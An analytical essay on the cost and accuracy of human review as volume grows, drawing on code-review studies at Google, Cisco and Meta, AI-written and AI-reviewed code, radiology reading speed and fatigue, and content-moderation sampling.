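The second row is a check on the first, since dividing one median by another can mislead. Google's roughly 25,000 programmers made about 100,000 changes a week. Each programmer spent a mean of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, for a total of about 80,000 hours, or about 48 minutes per change. This total includes time spent by second reviewers, who took part in just under a quarter of changes. It may be a little high because the 3.2-hour mean excludes people without data for all five weeks, who probably reviewed less.

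The low and high cases combine inputs that rarely occur together. Someone who reviews ten changes a week probably spends more than two hours on them. A more realistic range is about $50 to $160, and most of its width comes from the wage.

Interruptions could add to these costs. Khare and colleagues cite research that puts the average loss of focus after an interruption at 23 minutes, which would add $58 to a review at $150 an hour. But a programmer who leaves reviews until the end of the morning, or does several in a row, loses much less time per review.

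### Rework after submission

The cost per change above leaves out the work that review creates for the author. *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required* (Kansab, Sayagh and colleagues, 2025) measured this rework in about 23,600 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests, from four open-source projects. The study counted every line that authors added or deleted after submitting. Depending on the project, 66% to 73% of merge requests changed after submission. In the largest project, Omnibus, the median was 14 lines, but 26% of merge requests changed by at least 200 lines.

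Merge requests with more rework tended to take longer to review, but there were many exceptions. One that changed two lines took more than three months to merge, and another with 4,370 changed lines took four hours. The rank correlations between rework and review time were between 0.42 and 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. The paper classes anything from 0.3 to 0.5 as low, but its abstract overstates the result by saying that rework is "not correlated" with review time.

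These are elapsed times, so they cannot show whether rework takes up more of the reviewer's attention. The number of comments is probably a better guide to that, and its correlation with rework was higher, at 0.64 to 0.71. Reviewers didn't necessarily ask for all the rework, because anything the author added after opening the merge request counts as rework.

### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

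A common rule of thumb is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study, which ended in May 2006, of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software. Smart Bear Software analysed the data and also sold the review tool that Cisco used, as Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, acknowledged in an interview with Dr. Dobb's.

Over ten months, 50 programmers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. A tool recorded the size of each review and the hours people spent on it. Smart Bear's summary, CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, gives three limits based on the data: 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and no more than an hour or so per sitting.

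The evidence on defects comes from far fewer than the 2,500 reviews. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* examines the original chapter and reports that the analysts did not trust the defects logged in the tool, so they read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews instead. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counted as much as a crash. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the sampled reviews found none, leaving about 117 that found any.

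The speed limit has a further weakness. The study measured a review's effectiveness by its defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. It also reported that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate of about 15 an hour, whatever they were reviewing. If so, faster reviews must show a lower density:

> defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

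A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour has a defect density of 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 lines an hour, and 15 at 1,000. Fast reviewers would therefore score worse on density even if they found as many defects per paid hour. They may well have missed more in the lines they skimmed, but showing that requires a count of the defects they left behind.

The size limit is open to a similar objection. A single defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per thousand lines, so small reviews that find anything score highly. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example if much of the code has only moved from one file to another. Conley reports that reviewers read large and small changes at the same speed. If that was so, and reviewers found defects at a steady hourly rate, density should not have fallen with size. Smart Bear acknowledged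 that a few small reviews had especially high rates, which may account for part of the drop.

The one-hour limit comes partly from dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, although Smart Bear also cites other research showing that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

A later white paper from Smart Bear goes further, saying that reviewers who keep to these limits should find 70% to 90% of defects. The Cisco data can't support that figure, because the analysts counted only the defects that reviewers found. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so some very large changes probably account for much of the 3.2 million-line total.

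The Cisco study does not establish a threshold at 200 or 400 lines, though small changes may still be a good idea, and Google encourages them. The limit is irrelevant to many reviews, since the median change at Google was only 24 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing 24 lines would take less than four minutes, about a tenth of the time that Google's reviewers seem to have spent on the average change. Lines per hour is therefore a poor way to estimate review time for small changes, where reviewers presumably spend much of their time working out what the change is for. At TATA 1mg, the correlation between the number of lines and the elapsed review time was below 0.1 in every group.

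### The cost of finding a defect

At $150 an hour, Cisco's 15 defects an hour cost $10 each. Sadowski and colleagues surveyed Google programmers about a change that had recently gone through review, and two of the 44 who replied said the comments had found a bug. At that rate and $98 a review, a bug costs about $2,100 to find. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true share of reviews that find a bug could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%, which puts the cost between roughly $600 and $18,000.

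Different definitions of a defect probably explain most of the gap. Cisco's figure includes every improvement that a reviewer prompted, while Google's includes only what the code's author was willing to call a bug. Google's automatic checks also remove some bugs before a person looks at the code. Most of its changes are so small that there is little to find, and the majority of changes drew no comment except the approval.

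A cost per error averted would also have to account for the harm done by bad advice, which neither figure does. Eight of the 44 Google programmers said the comments on their change were unhelpful. Some of those changes were small configuration edits, where a reviewer has little to add.

A low defect count is also ambiguous. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code before review, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. In a sample it checked, reviewers still disputed the notes and asked about other parts of the code. Conley suspected that the explanations had made reviewers less critical, and pointed out that the study did not report how many defects were found in the annotated lines. Annotation makes review cheaper if Smart Bear is right, but worse if Conley is.

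Researchers could measure sensitivity directly by planting known bugs in a change and counting how many the reviewers catch. The best-known estimate comes from formal inspections, a different kind of review. According to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Michael Fagan reported in 1976 that these inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. They followed five steps, with a trained moderator, assigned roles and a meeting. Later research found that people noticed most defects while preparing alone, so much of the time spent in meetings may have found few additional defects. The 80% was the best result rather than the average, and one colleague reading a diff between other tasks is unlikely to match it.

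Kamalı and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers with AI assistance report more minor problems but no additional serious ones. An AI assistant could therefore lower the cost per defect found without preventing additional serious failures.

### What a cost per defect leaves out

An early Google employee who helped introduce code review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make programmers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs. Review also ensured that more than one person knew each part of the codebase, so knowledge wasn't lost when somebody left.

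The logs contain some evidence of this teaching. Programmers in their first year at Google received more than twice as many comments per change as colleagues who had been there longer. Reviewers also saw many files that they had never edited. Neither measurement shows how much anybody learned, but both are consistent with what programmers said. All 44 survey respondents considered code review valuable in general. They were less enthusiastic about the review they had just received. Of the 44, 24 called it a good use of their time and six did not.

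Attributing the whole $98 to bug-finding therefore overstates its cost. If half the value of a review came from teaching and more readable code, the cost per bug would fall from $2,100 to about $1,050. Nobody has measured the actual share, and it must vary, because reviewing a new recruit's first change involves far more teaching than reviewing a veteran's one-line fix.

Several of the programmers Dorner and colleagues surveyed also mentioned accountability. They expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code partly because an AI tool cannot take legal responsibility for it.

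### Reviewing code that AI wrote

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set out to double merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The researchers compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, and He et al. suspect that much of it reflects a shortage of reviewers. If handling time rose by as much, a $98 review would cost about $117. The smaller rise in comments suggests that handling time may have increased by less.

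However, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half still got a human approval with no comment. The average cost of human review per merged change may therefore have fallen, even if each careful review of AI-written code took longer.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reversals.

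The company merged AI-written and other pull requests at about the same rate, but research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that popular open-source projects on GitHub accepted pull requests from AI agents less often than those from people. Pull requests created with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were accepted less often than human-written ones even when the same person submitted both to the same project. One likely reason for the difference is that the company's employees had to answer to colleagues for what they submitted.

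A lower acceptance rate raises the review cost of each accepted change. If every submission costs $98 to review and projects accept 85%, each accepted change costs $115 in review. At 50% acceptance it costs $196. The real increase is probably smaller, because most rejected pull requests from AI agents close without a comment on any line of code. Many are duplicates, fail their automatic tests or get no further response from reviewers, so they take up little time.

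Comment counts are an unreliable measure of reviewer effort on agent-written pull requests, because telling an agent to try again takes seconds, while explaining a design flaw to a colleague can take much longer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. About 26% of human comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI agent, versus under 2% on the human-written ones.

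Other AI tools did much of the reviewing. Among agent-written pull requests that received any review, 58% had only AI reviewers and 8% had only human reviewers. For human-written pull requests, the figures were 53% and 25%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the human share could be higher. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was also becoming less common in open-source projects run by AI developers, whether or not the code showed detectable AI use.

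Studies of code show that reviewers may need to look for different faults in AI-written code than in human-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three AI models. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but had more serious security vulnerabilities and more leftover debugging code, while the human-written code had more maintainability problems. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the frequencies are out of date. The study also did not measure which faults a reviewer would have caught.

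### What an automated review costs

An AI reviewer can be very cheap to run. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested AI models on writing review comments for real pull requests. One pass by Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro had an F1 score of 19% and cost about 0.6 cents, apparently per pull request. Five combined passes by the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 20% and cost about 0.4 cents. Five combined passes by Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 24% and would cost roughly 3 cents if cost rises in proportion to the number of passes. These scores are a poor guide to how well today's models perform.

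Current AI review systems often do far more work on each change. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran five AI agents on 465 pull requests, four that reviewed code and one that made corrections. They measured cost in tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, which adds up to about 22% to 35% fewer for typical good code in their sample than for typical poor code.

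They also note that studies of AI reviewers in real companies report accuracy and adoption but not cost, so there are few published prices for current systems. He and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per programmer on Claude Code, and each programmer submitted about 44 pull requests, or about $19 each. Most of that presumably paid for writing code. If reviewing a change took as many tokens as writing it, an automated review would cost about as much as eight minutes of a programmer's time at $150 an hour.

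People still have to deal with the AI's comments. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose comments were right 75% of the time. At Ericsson, programmers judged 96% of 206 AI findings correct, but only 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix. A false alarm that takes two minutes to dismiss costs $5 at $150 an hour, roughly a thousand times the cost of the cheapest review in *SWR-Bench*.

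Khare and colleagues tested whether their own AI reviewer, DeputyDev, made reviews faster. It commented on a third of pull requests at TATA 1mg for a month in 2024, and the median review took 25 minutes with it and about 46 without. These are again elapsed times. Pull request authors got their first comments immediately instead of waiting for a colleague, so reviews could finish sooner even if human reviewers did just as much work.

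## What happens to cost and error when volume grows

In the simplest case, cost and errors both rise in proportion to volume. If one review costs $1.30 and reviewers make 29 mistakes per 1,000 items, as in the invented example earlier, then 100,000 items cost $130,000 and leave 2,900 mistakes, while a million items cost $1.3 million and leave 29,000. This calculation assumes that the team has time for the extra work, that reviewers keep the same pace and accuracy, and that every item gets its own review, but each of these assumptions can fail.

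### Waiting

When a reviewer has little spare time, a small increase in volume causes a large increase in waiting. For one reviewer, the standard formula from queueing theory is:

> average wait = handling time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work fills. At 80% utilisation, the average item waits 4 times the average handling time before the reviewer opens it, and at 95% it waits 19 times the average handling time.

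The formula follows from two equations relating the average wait, W, the handling time, S, and the average number of items waiting or under review, L. A new item has to wait for everything ahead of it, so W = L × S. L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each item spends in the system, W + S. Substituting this for L in the first equation gives W = arrival rate × S × (W + S). Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ, W = ρ(W + S), which rearranges to the formula.

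The table applies it to a code review of 39 minutes, the estimate from Google's median figures.

| Utilisation | Wait, in handling times | Wait for a 39-minute review | Wait if volume grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 39 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 5.9 hours | 64 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 12.4 hours | Grows without limit |

In the 90% row, 10% more volume adds 10% to the reviewer's working time but makes the wait 11 times as long. In the last row, work arrives faster than the reviewer can finish it, so the backlog keeps growing.

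The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that most are quick to review while a few take very long. The average wait would be half as long if every item took the same time, and longer than the formula gives if items arrived in bursts. The formula also leaves out priorities, which shorten the wait for urgent items and lengthen it for the rest.

Its biggest omission is that reviewers can share a queue. If ten reviewers take items from one queue and each is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is only about 1.7 handling times, because one slow item no longer holds up everything behind it. Sharing a queue also saves money. To keep the average wait at four handling times, a lone reviewer has to be idle 20% of the time but a team of ten only about 2%, so the team's cost per item is about 18% lower. This saving requires every reviewer to be able to handle every item, which is not always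 possible. For example, Facebook's one Maltese-language reviewer cannot pass a backlog to the 635 who cover German.

The formula suits full-time reviewers much better than programmers. The median programmer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week on review, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. At that utilisation, the formula gives an average wait of under three minutes, but the median review took nearly four hours from start to finish. Most of the delay must come from reviewers being busy with other work, so hiring more reviewers might shorten it less than asking the existing ones to respond sooner.

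### Reading faster

An organisation can also handle extra volume by having people work faster, for example by setting quotas for moderators. This lowers the cost per item but may reduce accuracy. The best evidence on how speed affects accuracy comes from radiology.

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Across the 60 cases read at each speed, they had 6 major misses at normal speed and 16 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

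Even so, the result suggests that hurrying radiologists is a poor way to save money. If a CT report normally takes 25 minutes and a radiologist's time costs £110 an hour, reporting twice as fast saves about £23 a scan. At the pilot's error rates, the hospital would save only about £140 for each additional major miss.

The 25-minute figure comes from a study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*. The study found no link between speed and mistakes. CT reports with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes, and comparison reports took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The study included only 27 CT examinations and 30 X-rays. Radiologists also spend longer on difficult scans, where mistakes are more likely, which could hide any harm from rushing.

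### Reading for longer

A service can also get more readings from its staff by lengthening their sessions. Psychologists have long warned against this because people lose alertness during long searches for rare targets, an effect called the "vigilance decrement". British researchers first reported it in the Second World War, when radar operators missed more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes.

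In England, two readers examine mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. If both work through a batch in the same order, they may be least alert for the same women. The CO-OPS trial tested a cheap way to avoid this by randomly assigning batches, covering 1.19 million women in total, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the rates of recall and disagreement were also almost identical.

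A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for alertness to fade. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the trial's data to follow readers as they examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The table adds the cost of reading time at £110 an hour.

| Women read since last break | Mean reading time | Cost of reading time | Women the reader would recall |
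|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 73.7 seconds | £2.25 | 4.66% |
| 100th | 60.6 seconds | £1.85 | 3.69% |
| 200th | 55.1 seconds | £1.68 | 3.24% |

Readers became 25% faster and raised fewer false alarms. The same pattern appeared when they worked through the batches backwards, so easier cases at the end of each batch cannot explain it. It also held among sessions of similar length, so it was not simply that faster readers chose to work longer. The researchers think that as a session goes on, readers require stronger evidence for a recall and stop searching each image sooner. Their ability to tell cancers from harmless features seemed to stay the same.

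The paper reports no significant change in cancer detection, but its figures are also consistent with a modest decline. The best estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women read, which compounds to about 4% over 100 women and 8% over 200. The margin of error over 200 women runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The estimate is close to that of a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19%, although the paper contrasts the two results. If the 8% estimate is right, then for every 1,000 women read, a first reader recalls about 14 fewer at the end of a long session than at the start and finds about 0.6 fewer cancers.

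The CO-OPS results are compatible with those of the 2015 pilot. The mammogram readers chose their own pace and breaks, sped up by a quarter and made a yes-or-no decision. The radiologists in the pilot had to double their speed while writing full reports on CT scans, which contain many more places to miss something. Letting screening readers work without interruption therefore looks fairly safe, but the results do not show that a manager can safely set a faster pace.

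### Busy shifts

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations from a teleradiology company, with 4,294 major discrepancies. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts with a major discrepancy, compared with 68 on all shifts. This difference doesn't show by itself that busy radiologists are less accurate, because a shift with more examinations is more likely to include a discrepancy even if the error rate per examination stays the same.

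However, a shift with 120 examinations has twice as many chances of an error as a shift with 60. Shifts with errors will therefore be busier than average even if the error rate per examination never changes. The size of this effect depends on how much shifts vary:

> average volume of shifts with an error ≈ mean volume + (standard deviation)² ÷ mean volume

If the error rate were constant, a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.2 would give about 121, slightly more than the 119 observed. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that higher volume made each reading less accurate.

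Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided this problem by dividing errors by the number of examinations. At one American academic hospital, they found 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with up to 19 examinations, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.60 on busier shifts. In a separate grouping, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 examinations. They call this 226% higher than the lowest rate, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.

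The paper recommends limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 examinations, which would be expensive. Reading 1,000 examinations takes 25 shifts at 40 per shift and about 53 at 19. If the lower limit cut the error rate from 2.60 to 1.34 per 1,000 examinations, the hospital would need about 22 extra shifts for each recorded error it avoided. The true cost per error avoided would be lower, because the hospital recorded only a fraction of its errors.

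It is also uncertain whether the limit would have this effect. The researchers did not adjust for shift length or examination difficulty, and they chose the cut-off points that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. The rate fell back to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more examinations, though there were few such shifts.

The evidence that errors increase near the end of long shifts is better. *Effect of shift schedule and volume* found that errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies rose from 1% of images earlier in the shift to 2% in the last two hours.

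Findings on whether radiologists make more errors at night are mixed. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, one analysis found major discrepancies in 0.15% of MRI and blood-vessel CT examinations by day and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rates were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected 25% of emergency reports written by day and 22% of those written at night, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages are far higher because a correction can be much less serious than a major discrepancy.

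### More code than people can review

AI has increased the volume of code much faster than organisations have added reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the new volume by the old cost per review would therefore overstate what the company spent.

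Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. By June 2026, the number of human comments per unit of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. If people had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%, so reviewers may be doing about as much work as they did in 2024.

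AI reviewers have not clearly solved the problem of keeping up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI for review, and the results did not support the idea that using it removes this difficulty. The tools may still be useful, since some developers had turned to AI because they were overloaded.

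*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. The maintainers, who run the projects, had more pull requests to handle afterwards. People submitted many more in the first month, and submissions from bots rose steadily. An automated reviewer can therefore save time on each change but still give maintainers more work if it encourages people to submit more changes.

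*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports equally steep growth. In one year, the lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about 3.1 times as many lines per developer (2.059 × 1.51), but this estimate is rough because the first figure may not cover all the changes included in the second. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

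The effect on review cost depends on how handling time varies with the length of a change. The work per developer grew by 51% if every review takes the same time, or by about 211% if the time rises in proportion to the number of lines. At TATA 1mg, the number of lines was only weakly linked to elapsed review time, which suggests that the true figure may be nearer 51%, but nobody at Meta has published handling times.

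### Letting software approve the safest changes

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without waiting for human review. Each change passes through a series of filters, and a person reviews any change that fails.

Fixed rules first exclude sensitive material, such as code that Meta publishes openly or that falls under financial reporting law. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, then ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a serious failure (a "production incident"). By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the safest 50% of changes from certain trusted AI tools. A language model then reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Every edit must also belong to a low-risk category, such as deleting unused code or adding a test, and the change must pass automatic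 checks.

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. Developers later reversed the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues conclude that automation can ease the backlog without compromising safety.

These rates do not show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. In the paper's example of how the risk score works, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, leaving 40% among the other 90% of changes. The incident rate is therefore six times the average in the flagged group and 0.44 times the average in the rest, a ratio of more than 13 to 1 before any difference in review. RADAR is usually much more selective than that, so selection alone might account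 for the fiftyfold difference.

RADAR's incidents need to be compared with those the same changes would have caused if people had reviewed them. Adams and colleagues mention that experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is useful evidence, but the experts were judging after the event. Meta could get better evidence by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so collecting a large sample would not take long.

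Reversal rates also miss bugs that nobody has noticed, and bugs may be more likely to go unnoticed in code that nobody has read.

Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. The paper says that safety did not decline but gives no separate incident rates for before and after. Its overall rates combine both periods, so a rise in incidents after the threshold was relaxed might not be visible in them.

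Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be a literal reduction, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case RADAR's time was about 77% shorter. If they mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, RADAR's time was about 70% shorter.

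The median "diff review wall time", which measures elapsed time rather than handling time, was 35% lower. RADAR saved about 11,000 hours if a person would have needed two minutes to review each of the 331,000 changes, or about 215,000 hours at the Google estimate of 39 minutes. The true saving is probably much nearer the lower figure, because the changes were simple. It is smaller still if many of them were human-written changes that RADAR let go live before a human review, since that only postpones the work. The changes left for people are also harder on average, so their average review will probably take longer.

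### One decision for many copies

Review cost can grow more slowly than volume when one decision covers many items, as when a platform blocks copies of a known illegal image. The cost per item is then:

> cost per item = cost of the decision ÷ number of copies + cost of matching one copy

If a human decision costs $1.30 and applies to 1,000 copies of an item, review costs 0.13 cents per copy, plus a tiny amount for matching. A thousand times as many copies would add almost nothing to the cost of human review.

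Meta does something similar with code. Some of its tools make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated command. Once people have approved the edit itself, RADAR can accept the resulting changes without checking each one. Radiology has no equivalent, because every examination is different.

Reusing a reviewer's decision on matching content also repeats any mistake in it. If a reviewer wrongly bans a news photograph, the platform will remove it from every account that posts it. The average error rate may be the same as with separate reviews, but the errors come in large groups. A correct match can also lead to a wrong decision, for example when one person posts an extremist video to praise it and another posts it to condemn it.

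It therefore makes sense for an organisation to spend more on decisions it will reuse. Suppose a $6.00 second review reduces the chance of a mistake from 5% to 2.5%. For a post that appears once, each error prevented costs $240. If the same decision applies to 1,000 copies of a post, each error prevented costs 24 cents. Because a platform rarely knows how far a post will spread, it could order the second review only once the number of copies passes a threshold.

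### Checking a sample

Checking a random sample costs even less, but it only estimates how many decisions are wrong. The number of items an organisation needs to check is:

> sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that keeps the estimate within the margin 95% of the time. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 items. At $1.30 each, the sample costs about $2,370.

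The sample size formula does not include volume, so a platform with 100 million decisions does not need a larger sample than one with a million. A small organisation that handles only 10,000 items needs slightly fewer, about 1,540, but above that volume the number barely changes.

But auditing a sample corrects only the errors in that sample. At a 5% error rate, 1,825 items include about 91 wrong decisions, and the table assumes that the auditors find and correct all of them.

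| Total decisions | Share checked | Wrong decisions | Still wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 500 | 409 |
| 1 million | 0.18% | 50,000 | 49,909 |
| 100 million | 0.0018% | 5 million | 4,999,909 |

Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point quadruples the number of items to review, to about 7,300. Separate estimates for the 24 languages for which Meta publishes Facebook's overturn rates would take about 43,800 items at the one-point margin, if the error rate in each language were about 5%.

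The sample also has to be random, which appealed decisions are not. At Ivanovic and colleagues' hospital, neuroradiologists on duty each checked three examinations that a computer had picked at random. With this method, the number of examinations the hospital checks depends on how many neuroradiologists are working, so if each one reads twice as many, the share it checks falls by half.

Reviewing a sample can still prevent errors outside it if many of them have the same cause. Suppose a fifth of a platform's mistakes come from one badly worded rule. Around 18 of the 91 errors in the sample would involve that rule, probably enough for an auditor to notice. If the platform makes a million decisions a month, rewriting the rule could prevent up to 10,000 mistakes a month.

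## What happens when items get harder or errors get rarer

An item's difficulty can be measured by how long reviewers take over it and how often they disagree about it, send it on for a second look, or get it wrong. An item can be difficult by one of these measures and easy by another. For example, radiologists can spend barely longer on a mammogram in which they miss a cancer than on a normal one, so judging by reading time alone would class that mammogram as easy.

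### Slow readings and missed cancers

*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports both reading times and missed cancers from a trial in Oslo. Four radiologists independently read each woman's images, two using ordinary mammograms and two using tomosynthesis. Screening found cancer in 230 of the 24,301 women. The table compares one of the mammogram readings with one of the tomosynthesis readings.

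| | Ordinary mammogram | Tomosynthesis with mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, normal examination | 25 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Median time, cancer the reader missed | 32 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Median time, cancer the reader found | 88 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Cancers missed | 84 of 230 (37%) | 36 of 230 (16%) |

On ordinary mammograms, radiologists spent three and a half times as long on the cancers they found as on normal images, though they may have spent some of that time describing and scoring the abnormality. They spent only seven seconds longer on the cancers they missed than on normal images. Most of the missed cancers were visible. When four radiologists re-examined the images years later, they judged that screening should have caught 44 of the 52 cancers that only one of the two mammogram readers had flagged. Reading time seems to depend on how suspicious an image looks.

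Tomosynthesis took about two and a half times as long to read as an ordinary mammogram, but readers missed less than half as many cancers. The rate of disagreement hardly changed, with one of the two readers missing 30% of the cancers the pair found on mammograms and 31% of those they found with tomosynthesis. In Bergen, tomosynthesis readings also took longer, but fewer of them went to discussion.

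Speed did not predict accuracy well among individual readers either. The two fastest readers of tomosynthesis, who took 36 to 46 seconds over normal examinations, caught 93% and 59% of the cancers in the examinations they read. The slowest reader took more than two and a half minutes and caught 88%. These percentages are rough because each of the three readers had only 17 to 44 cancers to find.

### How time grows with size

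Reading time rises more slowly than the number of images. Tomosynthesis produces many times as many images as a standard mammogram, but in the studies described earlier it took only 1.7 to about 4 times as long to read. Radiologists do not appear to lose accuracy by spending less time on each image, because they find more cancers with tomosynthesis.

The evidence on code is less consistent. At TATA 1mg, elapsed review time, which includes waiting, had almost no relationship to the number of lines. In one group of pull requests, it averaged 21 hours per line for changes of up to 50 lines and 0.6 hours per line for changes of 201 to 500, partly because a two-line fix can wait as long as a large feature. Khare and colleagues also excluded the largest quarter of pull requests from their analysis, which makes any effect of size harder to detect.

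Earlier studies cited in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reached different conclusions. One concluded that people review shorter GitHub pull requests faster. Another found that larger changes to the Linux kernel took longer to review but not to integrate. A third, covering 97,463 pull requests, could not establish that those with more lines stayed open longer.

One reason for a weak relationship between a change's length and its review time is that the reviewer has to stop other work and find out what the change is for, however short it is. In an example invented by Khare and colleagues, a 10-line change takes 10 minutes to review and a 100-line change takes 50, so splitting the larger change into ten 10-line changes would double the total reviewing time.

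Cisco's reviewers apparently spent longer on larger changes. Conley reports that they read at a constant speed, which would make their time proportional to the size of the change. Other reviewers might give every change about the same time and skim the large ones.

Unfamiliar code may be a bigger problem for reviewers than long code. According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the context of a change and the reasons for it, which a count of changed lines cannot measure.

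In content moderation, the employer often decides how much time an item gets. In Dublin, moderators on Zaicev's queue of threats and hate speech at first had about ten times as long per item as those on Gray's queue of pornography. Zaicev said that quality fell after the vendor cut that allowance, and the moderators in India left complex cases waiting. This evidence comes from time allowances and recollections rather than measured review times, but it suggests that when an employer sets a fixed time per item, difficult posts lead to more mistakes or a longer backlog.

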